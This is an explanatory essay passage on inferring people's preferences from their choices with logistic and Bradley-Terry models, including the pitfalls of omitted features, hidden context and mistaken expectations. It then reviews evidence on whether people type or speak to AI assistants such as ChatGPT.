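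The remaining methods are to make people choose actively instead of accepting a default, ask them what they want, and see what well-informed people choose. A phone that made people choose between calling and texting each time would stop them from texting just because the text box was already open, but it wouldn't remove their dread of calling. Asking people what they want also shows how confident they are in their choices, and Beshears and colleagues would trust confident choices more. Beshears and colleagues also warn that a little education often fails to change behaviour, so a student who read about Kumar and Epley's results might well keep emailing.

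Beshears and colleagues think governments and employers should offer advice only where the different measures of people's interests mostly agree, and should leave people free to ignore it. The measures agree fairly well about getting back in touch with an old friend. The students expected a call to bring them closer, and it did, while the extra awkwardness they feared did not occur on average, so calling would be decent advice. There is much less reason to think that texting was a mistake for Ana's bad news, or for two friends who have happily texted each other for years.

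## How can a missing feature mislead a preference model?

An assistant that sees only Ana's texts and calls must infer what she wants from her choices. The usual method uses a list of things that matter to her. If the list leaves something out, a developer can fit a model to every choice she has made and still predict the next one badly, or misjudge what would be good for her.

### The logistic choice rule

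The formula that turned seven texts out of ten into a score gap of 0.85 is the logistic choice rule. Machine-learning researchers call it the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians who published it in 1952, and according to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) it is still the usual basis for reward models. For any two options A and B, with utilities u_A and u_B in place of the earlier scores, it is

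P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B))

Two options with equal utility each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A utility lead of 1 gives the better option a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives it 88%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. These chances depend only on the difference between the utilities, so adding ten to both doesn't change them. Ana's choices between a call and a text can therefore show how much more she likes one than the other, but not how much she likes either.

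Economists derived the same formula differently, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains. In their version, Ana always picks the option she likes best at that moment, but the observer can't see some of her reasons, such as a sore throat on Monday. If these unseen reasons follow a suitable statistical distribution, her choices look random from outside and obey the logistic rule exactly. Much of the work on robots and AI treats the randomness as error instead. If Ana texts 73% of the time, the formula is the same whether a call suited her better the other 27% of the time or she chose by mistake.

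### An invented example

Suppose Ana wants advice about last year's quarrel with her brother, and a helpline lets her call an adviser or text one. Every number in this example is invented. Each option has a score for richness, control and exposure, in that order, and Ana's utility is

u = richness + control − exposure

Each of the three therefore has a true weight of 1. A call scores (1, 0, 1) because it is rich, gives her no chance to revise, and lets the adviser hear her voice. A text scores (0, 1, 0). The call is worth 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 to her and the text is worth 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so she texts 73% of the time.

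A theorist who counts only richness, also with a weight of 1, values the call at 1 and the text at 0, so he predicts that Ana will text 27% of the time. (His theory is simpler than Daft and Lengel's, though a family quarrel is surely equivocal enough for them to favour a call too.) Control and exposure are omitted features, meaning that they affect Ana's choices but are missing from his model. He will at least discover his error, because Ana texts far more often than he predicts.

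Another analyst might estimate the weight from Ana's choices instead of assuming it, but still measure only richness. To predict that Ana chooses the less rich option 73% of the time, the analyst has to give richness a weight of −1. The model now reproduces Ana's behaviour perfectly, and the analyst reports that Ana dislikes rich media.

The helpline then introduces voice notes, which score (1, 1, 0.5). Ana can re-record one until she is happy with it, but the adviser still hears her voice. The analyst values a voice note at −1 and a text at 0, so she predicts that Ana will choose the voice note 27% of the time. The voice note's true utility is 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, half a unit more than a text's, so Ana chooses it 62% of the time.

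The analyst went wrong because a call differs from a text in three ways, and the model included only richness. Moving from text to call adds a unit of richness, which Ana likes, but it also removes a unit of control and adds a unit of exposure, both of which she dislikes. The net effect is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and the model attributes all of it to richness. That does no harm as long as richness always comes with exposure and without control, but voice notes don't fit that pattern.

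*Omitted Product Attributes in Discrete Choice Models* examined how customers chose among cable, satellite and antenna television. If the more expensive services are also better in ways the researcher hasn't recorded, customers will seem less sensitive to price than they are. Correcting for the missing attributes substantially increased the estimated response to price.

Omitting a feature can distort a logistic model even if that feature is unrelated to the included ones. *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model* notes that the omission pushes the other weights towards zero. Suppose a feature of speaking has a true weight of 1 in Ana's choice between speaking and typing. Half the time she is cooking, which adds 2 in favour of speaking, and half the time she is on a quiet train, which subtracts 2. She speaks 95% of the time in the kitchen and 27% on the train, or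 61% overall. An analyst who doesn't know where she is will estimate the weight at 0.45 instead of 1. The 61% forecast is still right on average, and in the paper's simulations the estimated effect on people's choices was likewise preserved even when the weights shrank. But that forecast would be a poor guide for an assistant deciding what to offer her on the train.

### Which comparisons separate the weights

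The analyst might accept that she should include control and exposure, go back to the same records, and try to estimate all three weights. She can't. Let r, c and e be the weights on richness, control and exposure. The records of calls and texts tell her only that

−r + c + e = 1

The true weights (1, 1, 1) satisfy this equation, and so does the analyst's original answer, (−1, 0, 0). So do (0, 1, 0), which would mean Ana cares only about control, and (0, 0, 1), which would mean she cares only about exposure. When different explanations imply the same data, economists call it a failure of identification.

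More records of the same kind don't help the analyst separate the three terms. With a thousand choices between calling and texting, she can estimate the gap of 1 with a standard error of about 0.07, and with a million choices, about 0.002. But she is still estimating only the sum of the terms, and many combinations of values could produce the same sum.

Different comparisons do help. Suppose the helpline also offers speech with an automated adviser. This scores (1, 0, 0) because Ana can't revise what she says but no person hears her. The table shows how often she would choose each medium over a text.

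| Medium | Richness | Control | Exposure | Utility | Chosen over a text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | n/a |
| Call | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 27% |
| Voice note | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 62% |
| Speech to a machine | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

Ana chooses between a machine and a text equally often, so r − c = 0. Putting this into the first equation gives e = 1. The choices between voice notes and texts show that r − 0.5e = 0.5, so r = 1 and therefore c = 1. The machine is useful because it differs from a call only in exposure.

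In general, the differences between the options people compare must span all the features. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) describes this as the usual condition for this kind of model. Otherwise, one weight could be traded off against another without changing any comparison. Three suitable comparisons are enough to determine three weights, but repeating the same comparison a million times is not.

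Even three suitable comparisons can give the wrong weights if the scores are wrong. Perhaps Ana feels self-conscious when she speaks to a machine, so its exposure is really 0.5. She would then choose it over a text 38% of the time. An analyst who still scores its exposure as 0 will get weights of 0.75 for richness, 1.25 for control and 0.5 for exposure. There are as many weights as comparisons, so the fit is always exact and can't reveal the mistake. The analyst would need a fourth option to check the result, and still couldn't rule out another omitted feature, such as a suspicion that machines give worse advice.

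Varied comparisons can also reveal that a model is too simple. If the analyst fits richness alone to equal numbers of all three comparisons, she gets a weight of about −0.15 and predicts that Ana will choose the richer medium 46% of the time in each. Ana actually chooses it 27%, 62% and 50% of the time, which is visibly different. The analyst could not see this mismatch when she compared only calls and texts.

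Features are seldom perfectly correlated in practice, but strong correlations can also mislead a model. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) trained reward models on AI responses with known ratings for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated preferences that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following three quarters, and varied how strongly the two ratings were correlated in the training data. On new examples like the training ones, accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.3% with no correlation to 67.6% with a correlation of 0.9. On examples where the correlation was reversed, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

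A developer who tested such a model only on more of the same data would think it was fine. The correlation in the full dataset was 0.63, so the problem isn't confined to extreme cases. Here more data would eventually help, because the two features don't always vary together, but a great deal might be needed. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend varying the features deliberately instead of collecting whatever comparisons users happen to produce. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, had earlier warned that overlooking even one of many factors can lead to undesirable behaviour once a system optimises what it has learned.

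Two studies of robots suggest how to choose the comparisons. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that if a person's demonstrations carry no information about a feature, every possible weight on that feature fits them equally well. It proposes asking the person to explain that feature. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) also detects features that the demonstrations leave unsettled, and it targets them with further comparisons. Both methods start from a list of candidate features, so Ana won't get a question about exposure unless someone has thought to list it.

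A model with wrongly divided weights can still be useful. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps model of drivers' preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Most drivers presumably keep choosing among similar kinds of road, so it matters little why they avoid a particular hill. But Rawat and Rust also show that setting each option's reward to the logarithm of how often people choose it will fit any pattern of behaviour perfectly. Such a fit is no reason to trust the model's predictions when circumstances change.

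### Options the person never had

To apply the logistic rule, an analyst also has to know which options Ana had. Another user, Ben, prefers calls to texts by a gap of 1, so he calls 73% of the time when he can. The helpline's phone lines are open on only a quarter of the occasions when he wants advice, and he texts on all the others, so he texts 82% of the time overall. An analyst who assumes that he could always have called will estimate a gap of 1.5 in favour of texting, when he actually prefers calling. Collecting more of Ben's texts would only make her more confident in the wrong estimate, whereas a record of the opening hours would let her correct it.

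*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes an example of this kind of error. A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye, and doesn't notice a cheaper packet on the shelf with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two packets will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. A record of opening hours wouldn't help here, because the cheaper packet was available.

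They then simulated people showing a robot how to cross a grid with patches of lava. In one case, a person could demonstrate only two paths, both bad, and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed the person could also have chosen shorter paths with less lava. Because the person seemed to have rejected those, the robot inferred that people prefer long paths through lava.

Errors like this caused the largest average loss, about 2.06, when the assumed list and the real one each contained options the other lacked and the best option was only on the assumed list. The average loss was 0.23 when the assumed list contained all the real options plus some imaginary ones, including the best. The median loss was zero for every type of error, so the mistake made no practical difference in most runs. Freedman and colleagues also prove that the errors cancel on average if a person would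 make the same choice from either list and each list is equally likely to be the real one.

They suggest that designers should assume too many options rather than too few, and perhaps check with the person when a choice looks odd. The first suggestion is reasonable for their simulations, in which they mostly drew the lists of options at random. It wouldn't help with Ben, because the analyst's list for him was already too long. It would be better to ask him and the shopper which options they had considered.

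### Differences between people that the data hide

A feature may be missing from the description of the person instead of the medium. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for any information that affects people's judgements but isn't an input to the model. It might be a rater's income, the instructions she was following, or the day of the week. If a developer pooled the choices of the anxious and lonely phone users in Reid and Reid's survey without knowing who was anxious and who was lonely, that difference would be hidden context.

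Their main example is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mentioning the grants lowers utility by 1 for each of the 80% of students who are well off and raises it by 10 for each of the other 20%. The average effect is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the assistant should mention the grants if the aim is to raise average utility. But if every student picks the response she prefers, the response that leaves the grants out wins 80% of comparisons, and the fitted model scores it about 1.4 higher.

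If the poorer students gained only 1 unit, the average effect would be −0.6, and leaving the grants out would be right. The comparisons would look the same, because each student says only which response she prefers, not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when context is hidden, no method that relies only on such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility, even with unlimited comparisons.

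The usual method instead recovers the ranking given by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins. This isn't always bad. If hidden context adds the same kind of noise to every option, the ranking generally matches the one by average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues also acknowledge that a rule that gave full weight to intense preferences could let a few extreme users decide everything.

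People's choices may also be noisy, as in the logistic rule, in which case they reveal a little about how strong people's preferences are. But *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that for a standard class of models, the fitted weights are an average in which people with strong preferences count for less than people with weak ones. If someone who is already 99% certain to text comes to dislike calls even more, her choices hardly change.

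Some hidden differences between people are correlated with the questions they ask. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts and the general public using the same assistant. The experts ask about obscure topics, get answers full of jargon, and like them. The model may then learn that jargon is good for obscure topics, when it is only good for experts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also tested a version of this problem on a well-known dataset of AI conversations, in which some people judged how helpful the responses were and others how harmless. When each group had seen only its own kind of prompt, all three of their models got just under 55% right on the other kind. Mixing the prompts in training raised accuracy, and a model designed to ignore the type of prompt raised it significantly further, especially when each group still saw mostly its own kind.

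An easier remedy is to ask the same person twice. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) consider developers who have one anonymous either/or answer from each person and find an even split. Everyone might be choosing more or less at random, the group might be divided between people with firm, opposing preferences, or nobody might have a preference and the form made them pick. They prove that developers can learn the overall split from such data, but not which of these explains it.

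Suppose, as before, that half of an assistant's users text 88% of the time and the other half 12%. Answers from two users picked at random disagree half the time, but two answers from the same user disagree only 21% of the time, which shows that users differ in consistent ways. If everyone were choosing at random, both figures would be 50%. Adding "no preference" as an answer can show how many people had no preference, which repeated answers can't. Saravanan and colleagues need both kinds of data to tell a developer whether to average out the disagreement, adapt to each user, or ask more questions. They tested their methods only on simulated data, and real people may repeat an answer because they remember giving it.

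Neither change fully measures how strongly people feel. Comparisons alone can't show both how much people value a response on average and how widely they differ over it. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds judgements against a fixed standard, such as whether a response is good enough to use. With two such standards, a developer can recover both quantities, assuming people's valuations follow a normal distribution.

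Surveys can also help sort people. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) describes a method that compares the real choices of people who gave the same answers about imagined scenarios. These answers needn't be accurate forecasts. An anxious user and a lonely user may both misjudge how often they will call, but as long as they misjudge it differently, their answers can still be used to tell them apart.

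### Exposure expected and exposure felt

Even if the analyst knows Ana's options, has the right features, and has correctly estimated each weight as 1, the analyst still doesn't know whether Ana is better off texting. Ana chooses based on how exposed she expects to feel, which may differ from how exposed she ends up feeling.

If the expected exposure of a call stays at 1, she texts 73% of the time. We can consider three ways a call might turn out.

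| How the call feels | Felt exposure | Felt value of call | Felt value of text | Better for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As exposing as she feared | 1 | 0 | 1 | Text |
| She doesn't notice being heard | 0 | 1 | 1 | Equal |
| Being heard is a comfort | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | Call |

Ana's choices are the same in every row, including her choices about voice notes and machines, because she bases them all on what she expects. An assistant that learned her preferences perfectly would steer her towards texting in each case, and in the last row that would be a mistake. Knowing that she overestimates how awkward a call will be isn't enough to correct this, because whether her error matters depends on how much she values richness and control. In the middle row she is completely wrong about the awkwardness, yet with these numbers she still loses nothing by texting.

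*Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) describes the general problem that observed choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations. Economists therefore commonly assume what people expect. The most convenient assumption is rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. It would put Ana in the first row. Rawat and Rust call this assumption strong, and Kumar and Epley's students give a reason to doubt it for at least some calls, because on average they expected a call to an old friend to be more awkward than it was.

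Manski recommended asking people what they expect. An assistant could ask Ana before a call how exposed she expects to feel, and afterward how exposed she felt. The first answer would help separate her belief from how much she minds exposure, and the second would show which row she is in. But if she always texts, someone would have to persuade her to make some calls before she could report how they felt.

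If we know a person's goal, we can infer their beliefs from their choices. Rawat and Rust cite a study that inferred what professional tennis players believe about their serves by assuming that a server wants to win the game. A talk about a family quarrel has no agreed measure of success, so the same method can't recover Ana's beliefs.

*Discrete Choice under Congestion* (2026) makes a similar distinction for people who apply for scarce places and misjudge their chances of getting in. They choose where to apply based on their beliefs, but how well they do depends on their true chances. A researcher with admission records can measure the gap between believed and true chances, but there is no comparable record of how exposed people feel on a phone call.

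AI researchers have begun to collect feedback after the event. *RLHS* (2025) shows raters the simulated consequences of an assistant's advice before they rate it, and argues that hindsight generally reduces the harm from people's poor forecasts. The method is only as good as the simulation, and a drug's side effects are probably easier to simulate than a brother's reaction.

Adding more raters doesn't cancel a mistake they all make. *BA-DPO* (2026) divides rater bias into a part that raters share and a part that varies between them. The model isn't told who is rating, so it can't represent the part that varies. The shared part depends only on the prompt and the response, as a real preference would, and training can build it into the reward. Asking the same people again wouldn't reveal a shared mistake either, because each person would repeat it.

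A small shift in raters' preferences may be enough to mislead a preference model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers raters whose temporary state raises their chance of preferring one response from 50% to 53%. Under the logistic rule, this adds about 0.12 to the gap between the two responses' scores. That hardly matters for one pair, but if it recurs across a class of prompts, it gives one style of response a steady advantage, which training may exaggerate. The paper also cites evidence that larger datasets don't reliably prevent this.

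### When any goal fits

All three rows of the table assume that Ana tries to get what she wants and makes at most one mistake. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what can be inferred without assuming anything about how well people choose. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which includes all her biases and turns her wants into actions. An observer sees her actions but neither the reward function nor the planner.

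They first prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, because for any goal there is a planner that ignores it and produces exactly what the person does. This is nearly trivial. Their more surprising result is that the obvious remedy, preferring simple explanations to contrived ones as scientists do, doesn't help.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. One very short program gives Ana no wants and a planner that simply lists what she does. Another gives her a single want, to do whatever she does, and makes her perfect at it. They argue, plausibly though without proof, that a sensible account of Ana has to be longer because it must also record what her biases are and how strong each one is. They mention experiments in which irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, more so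 for chocolate than for wine.

For any explanation, there is another of about the same length with the opposite goal. To see this in Ana's case, add a number β to the logistic rule for how reliably she picks the better option:

P(text over call) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(u_text − u_call))

So far β has been 1. If β is instead −1 and all three weights change sign, Ana dislikes richness and control, likes exposure, and tends to choose whatever she likes less. A call is still worth 0 to her, but a text is worth −1, so the gap is −1, and multiplying it by β gives +1. She still texts 73% of the time, and she still chooses the voice note over a text 62% of the time and the machine 50% of the time. No comparison, including those that separated the three weights, can rule out this version of Ana, because the two minus signs always cancel.

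Armstrong and Mindermann give a less far-fetched example. Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a full house, which beats everything except the four tens that Bob might have. She calls, which could serve either of two opposite goals. If she wants money, she has presumably decided that four tens are unlikely. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she has presumably noticed his confidence and concluded that he has them.

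They admit that in real life we could find out by watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. But that works only because we already assume a lot about people, such as that someone who knowingly lets Bob win probably wants him to. They call such beliefs normative assumptions and argue that no amount of observation can supply them. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests they share many of these assumptions.

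Less extreme assumptions lead to milder versions of the problem. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) notes that for several standard models of imperfect choosing, even a record of what someone picks from every possible menu fits more than one explanation. Some economists therefore turn to evidence other than choices. However, *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) shows that choices alone can reveal people's welfare for one particular form of inattention, provided that prices vary. That result depends heavily on the assumption about the form of inattention, and it doesn't apply to Ana, who never sees a price because her phone plan covers both calls and texts.

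Strong assumptions can make it possible to infer preferences from very little data. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives an example in which a researcher works out what a child enjoys from her reactions to four stories. To do this, the researcher must already know which four features matter to children and how strongly this child thinks each story has them. If the researcher is wrong about either, the answer will be precise but mistaken.

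We can dismiss the reversed Ana by assuming only that people's choices get them what they want more often than the opposite choices would, which few people would dispute. But that assumption doesn't help us choose among the three rows of the table, because in all of them Ana chooses sensibly given what she expects. An assistant's developer would have to find out how her calls actually feel to her, then decide whether that should outweigh her wish to text.

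## Do control, asynchrony and social exposure shape how people use AI assistants?

In the invented helpline example, Ana could speak to an automated adviser, and her exposure score was 0 because no person would hear her. If people text each other partly to avoid judgement, they should have one less reason to type when they are talking to a machine. Ana might then be happy to speak to an assistant, and type only when she wants to edit, take her time or keep quiet.

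People seem less guarded when they think no human is listening, and they want to be able to pause and to have a say in when an assistant contacts them. It is much less clear that these factors determine whether they type or talk.

| Feature | What should be true if the explanation for texting carries over | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Social exposure | People are less guarded when they believe no person is listening | Supported |
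| Social exposure | Emotional subjects push people towards typing | Contradicted by ChatGPT use in 2024 |
| Control | People prefer a voice assistant that lets them pause | Supported, by the developer's own tests |
| Control | People type so that they can edit | Untested |
| Control | People want a say in when an assistant contacts them | Supported, mostly by small or staged studies |
| Asynchrony | People choose agents because they can leave them to work | Untested |

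### Typed and spoken use

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) says that more than 150 million people speak to ChatGPT each week. ChatGPT passed 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and was close to a billion by the middle of the year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). So roughly one in six weekly users speaks to it.

That count includes dictation, which turns speech into text that the user can correct before sending. People who dictate have to speak aloud but keep control over the wording, so it would help to count dictation and live conversation separately. The 150 million figure is also a count of people, not messages, so it includes a father who types fifty questions and asks for one bedtime story aloud.

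OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) divides ChatGPT messages by topic, region, age and whether they concern work, but not by whether they were typed or spoken, so outsiders can't tell how much of ChatGPT's use is typed.

Surveys don't settle the question either. Rainie (2025) reports in *Close encounters of the AI kind* that 65% of American chatbot users had held a spoken conversation with one, and that 34% did so regularly. The survey covered 500 users in January 2025, with a margin of error of 5.1 points, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The increasingly human-like way people are engaging with language models*. Yet almost 70% of participants in a large ChatGPT trial from about the same period had never used its voice mode. The survey asked about all chatbots and the trial about only one, but the gap is still wide.

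Many people may also have typed because the voice version was worse. Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's voice models began passing questions to its best text models only in July 2026, and that executives acknowledged the earlier limitation. Before then, a user who wanted the best answer had a good reason to type even if she preferred to speak, so early voice modes, like the Picturephone, were a poor test of what people want.

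### Four weeks of typing or talking

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised study by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned them to use text, a neutral, professional voice, or a warmer, more engaging voice. They also assigned each person to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

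A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports that 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished the study. It also reports that a platform limitation meant people in the voice groups could still type, which may have blurred the differences between groups.

The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (compulsive use that does harm). The table compares the voice groups with the text group, adjusted for time spent with the chatbot. Negative numbers mean the voice group did better. Loneliness has a four-point scale, and the other two measures in the table have five-point scales.

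| | Text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes a day | 4.35 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| Loneliness, compared with text | n/a | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence, compared with text | n/a | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use, compared with text | n/a | −0.03 | −0.04 |

These differences favour voice, but they are small. The adjustment also makes them harder to interpret, because the medium itself affected how long people spent. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was a fairly heavy user by the standards of the text group, while someone who spent six minutes with the engaging voice was about average. The adjusted figures may therefore compare unusually attached typists with ordinary talkers, which would flatter voice. (Nor do the extra minutes show that people liked voice more, since it takes longer to hear an answer than to read it.)

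The advantage of voice faded among people who used the chatbot more. In every medium, those who spent longer with it ended up lonelier, saw less of other people, and reported more dependence and problematic use. Longer use was associated with a sharper drop in contact with others and a sharper rise in problematic use with the neutral voice than with text. But the researchers didn't assign how long people used the chatbot, and people may well chat more when they're lonely. Use ranged from about 1 to 28 minutes a day, and few people were among the heaviest users.

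Fang and colleagues had no group that went without a chatbot, so they can't say whether typing to ChatGPT is better or worse for people than not using it. The slight fall in loneliness across all groups might come from the time of year. The trial also can't show which medium people would have picked. It is weak evidence that moderate use of a voice assistant would do Ana no more harm than typing, and no evidence that she would prefer it.

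### What people say to each medium

In the trial, people who typed disclosed more about themselves than people who spoke, as measured by an automated scorer. Fang and colleagues suggest that typing is more private, especially in public places, which fits the exposure explanation for texting.

However, the chatbot also behaved differently. It gave empathetic responses in 47% of its text messages, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one, and it disclosed more about "itself" in text. People may have opened up because the written replies were warmer. The researchers didn't record where people were when they used the chatbot, so they couldn't check their own explanation.

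Outside the trial, Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers over 398,707 ChatGPT conversations from late 2024, looking for emotional cues such as a user seeking support. Most of these cues appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in typed ones. When the researchers assigned the medium at random, that large gap disappeared, and the cues were often more common in text.

The most likely reason is that people choose voice for different kinds of conversations, or that different people choose it. Typed conversations presumably include a lot of coding and office work. The trial suggests that speaking doesn't make people emotional, but an analyst who saw only the live conversations might conclude that it does.

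The live conversations are better evidence of what people choose, though, and they go against the idea that emotional subjects push people towards typing. Most emotional conversations may still be typed. Suppose that 50 conversations in 1,000 are spoken, and that 10% of those are emotional, compared with 2% of the typed ones. Then 5 emotional conversations are spoken and 19 are typed, so people type 79% of the emotional ones. But they type 95% of the others, so speech is more likely when the subject is emotional.

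Loneliness could explain this. Lonely people may like talking to ChatGPT, as those in Reid and Reid's survey liked calling, and may also have more emotional conversations with it. Voice conversations would then be more emotional on average, even if each of these people would type about the most embarrassing things. The totals can't show whether this is the explanation. Voice mode was also fairly new in 2024, and its early users may not resemble the people who use it now.

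### Who is listening

Experiments can vary the listener while keeping the medium the same. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues had people answer health-screening questions from a virtual interviewer, an animated woman on a screen. They told half the participants that a computer controlled her, and the other half that a person in another room controlled her and could see and hear them. Regardless of what participants were told, a person controlled her in some interviews and a computer in the rest.

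People who believed they were talking to a computer reported being less afraid to disclose things about themselves and trying less hard to make a good impression. Whether a person or a computer actually controlled the interviewer made no difference to either. Everyone spoke aloud to the same face, so the medium was equally rich whatever they believed about the listener. This suggests that social exposure depends on who people think is judging them as well as on how many cues they give off.

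The result is weakened by how many participants were lost, since the researchers recruited 239 people but analysed only 154. Some sessions went wrong, and the researchers dropped participants who hadn't believed what they were told about who was in control. The people who remained may have been more trusting than most.

In an earlier study, *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure*, Kang and Gratch found that socially anxious people disclosed more to virtual humans than to videos of real people. Jianna Jin, Jesse Walker and Rebecca Walker Reczek found that people buying something embarrassing preferred a clearly labelled chatbot to a human sales agent.

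More recent surveys suggest that many people do confide in machines. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* says that 27% of American adults online have social or emotional interactions with AI, and that some of them prefer it to dealing with people. But the details come from a sample of 1,000 people who already used AI this way (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), so they can't show how many others tried it and felt foolish. People may also prefer AI for reasons unrelated to judgement, such as its availability at night.

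People still respond differently in speech and in text when the listener is a machine. *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews* (Valli, 2026) compared 252 interviews in which an AI system asked the questions and people answered by voice, by text or by whichever they liked. Spoken answers had more than three times as many words as typed ones and covered 28% more themes. Participants said they were about equally willing to open up in each medium, but 55% would rather have used text, citing comfort and privacy.

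That is a narrow majority. If all 252 people chose between the two, a 55% share could easily arise by chance even if preferences were evenly split. Valli is also head of research at Glaut, the company whose platform ran the interviews, though it's hard to see why that would favour text. More importantly, participants knew that researchers would use their answers, so they still had a human audience even though an AI asked the questions.

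AI assistants now keep what people tell them, whereas an old explanation for why people are honest with computers, quoted by Gratch and colleagues, is that their answers seem to "disappear" into the machine. Axios reports that OpenAI stores voice recordings for 30 days, though users can delete them sooner and the company doesn't train on them unless a user agrees. Assistants with memory can also bring up an old conversation in a new one.

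Suppose Ana tells an assistant at home that she can't stand her brother's wife. Nobody reacts, so the immediate exposure is close to zero. But her flatmate may hear her through the wall, or her brother may borrow her phone and find the conversation. Typing would prevent only the first. These experiments can't show how much such risks affect people, including whether storage and memory make them more guarded. Gratch and colleagues told both groups that the system preserved their anonymity, and everyone in the ChatGPT trial had memory switched on.

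### Pauses, edits and unrequested contact

In a live conversation, people need some control over when their turn ends. OpenAI says its older voice models treated silence as the end of the user's turn, so a pause for thought or background noise could make the model start talking. In the trial, Fang and colleagues found that the engaging voice seemed to ignore a user's boundaries in about 14% of its messages, compared with 3% for text. They thought this might be because the chatbot interrupted people who were still working out what to say.

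OpenAI's newer model, GPT-Live, listens and speaks at the same time, and selects many times a second whether to talk, keep listening or stay quiet. According to OpenAI, testers in matched five-to-ten-minute conversations strongly preferred it to the older voice mode, both overall and for how it handled turns and interruptions. This supports the idea that people value control over the pace of a conversation. But OpenAI ran the tests, the new model was also more capable, and nobody in the comparison could choose to type.

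Better handling of pauses also doesn't let speakers take a sentence back before the listener hears it. The studies of assistants here don't test whether people type so that they can edit. The students Walther studied edited more when they wanted to impress the person who would read the message. People have less reason to impress an assistant, but a vague request can produce a useless answer, so Ana might edit for accuracy instead. Or she might not edit at all, because she can correct herself in the next message without offending anyone.

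The usability researcher Nielsen (2026) argues in *Predicting the AI Interface 30 Years Ago* that people often discover what they want only during a conversation. If he is right, drafting carefully will matter less to them than changing direction quickly, which they may be able to do just as well by talking as by typing.

Some assistants make contact first, with a reminder or a suggestion. The assistant then picks the moment, as a telephone caller does, so people lose a kind of control that texting gives them. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a review of earlier research that people's reactions depend heavily on what they are doing, how useful the message is, and whether the assistant asks before it acts. People who get badly timed messages may ignore the assistant or turn the feature off. Much of the reviewed research used storyboards, or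 had a person secretly operate the assistant, so it mostly shows how people respond to staged examples.

Xuan and colleagues then built an assistant that learns these preferences. They used language models to simulate 1,000 people living through a week of daily life and reacting to an assistant's offers of help. They used these reactions to train a model on five kinds of preference, including when to interrupt, how much to do without asking, and how much detail to give. The model then adjusted to each real user based on simple feedback.

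In a study with 34 people, participants more often preferred the personalised assistant's responses, and they reported more trust and comfort over several sessions. This supports the idea that timing and control matter and that people differ in their preferences for both. But the sample was small, the scenarios were not taken from the participants' own daily lives, and people may come to trust any assistant more as they get used to it.

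### Agents that work while the user is away

Asynchrony works differently when one party is a machine. If Ana doesn't answer her brother for three days, he may be hurt, but she can leave an assistant for a month without an excuse. With agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, she is the one who waits. Nielsen describes coding agents that work for 20 minutes while the user does something else.

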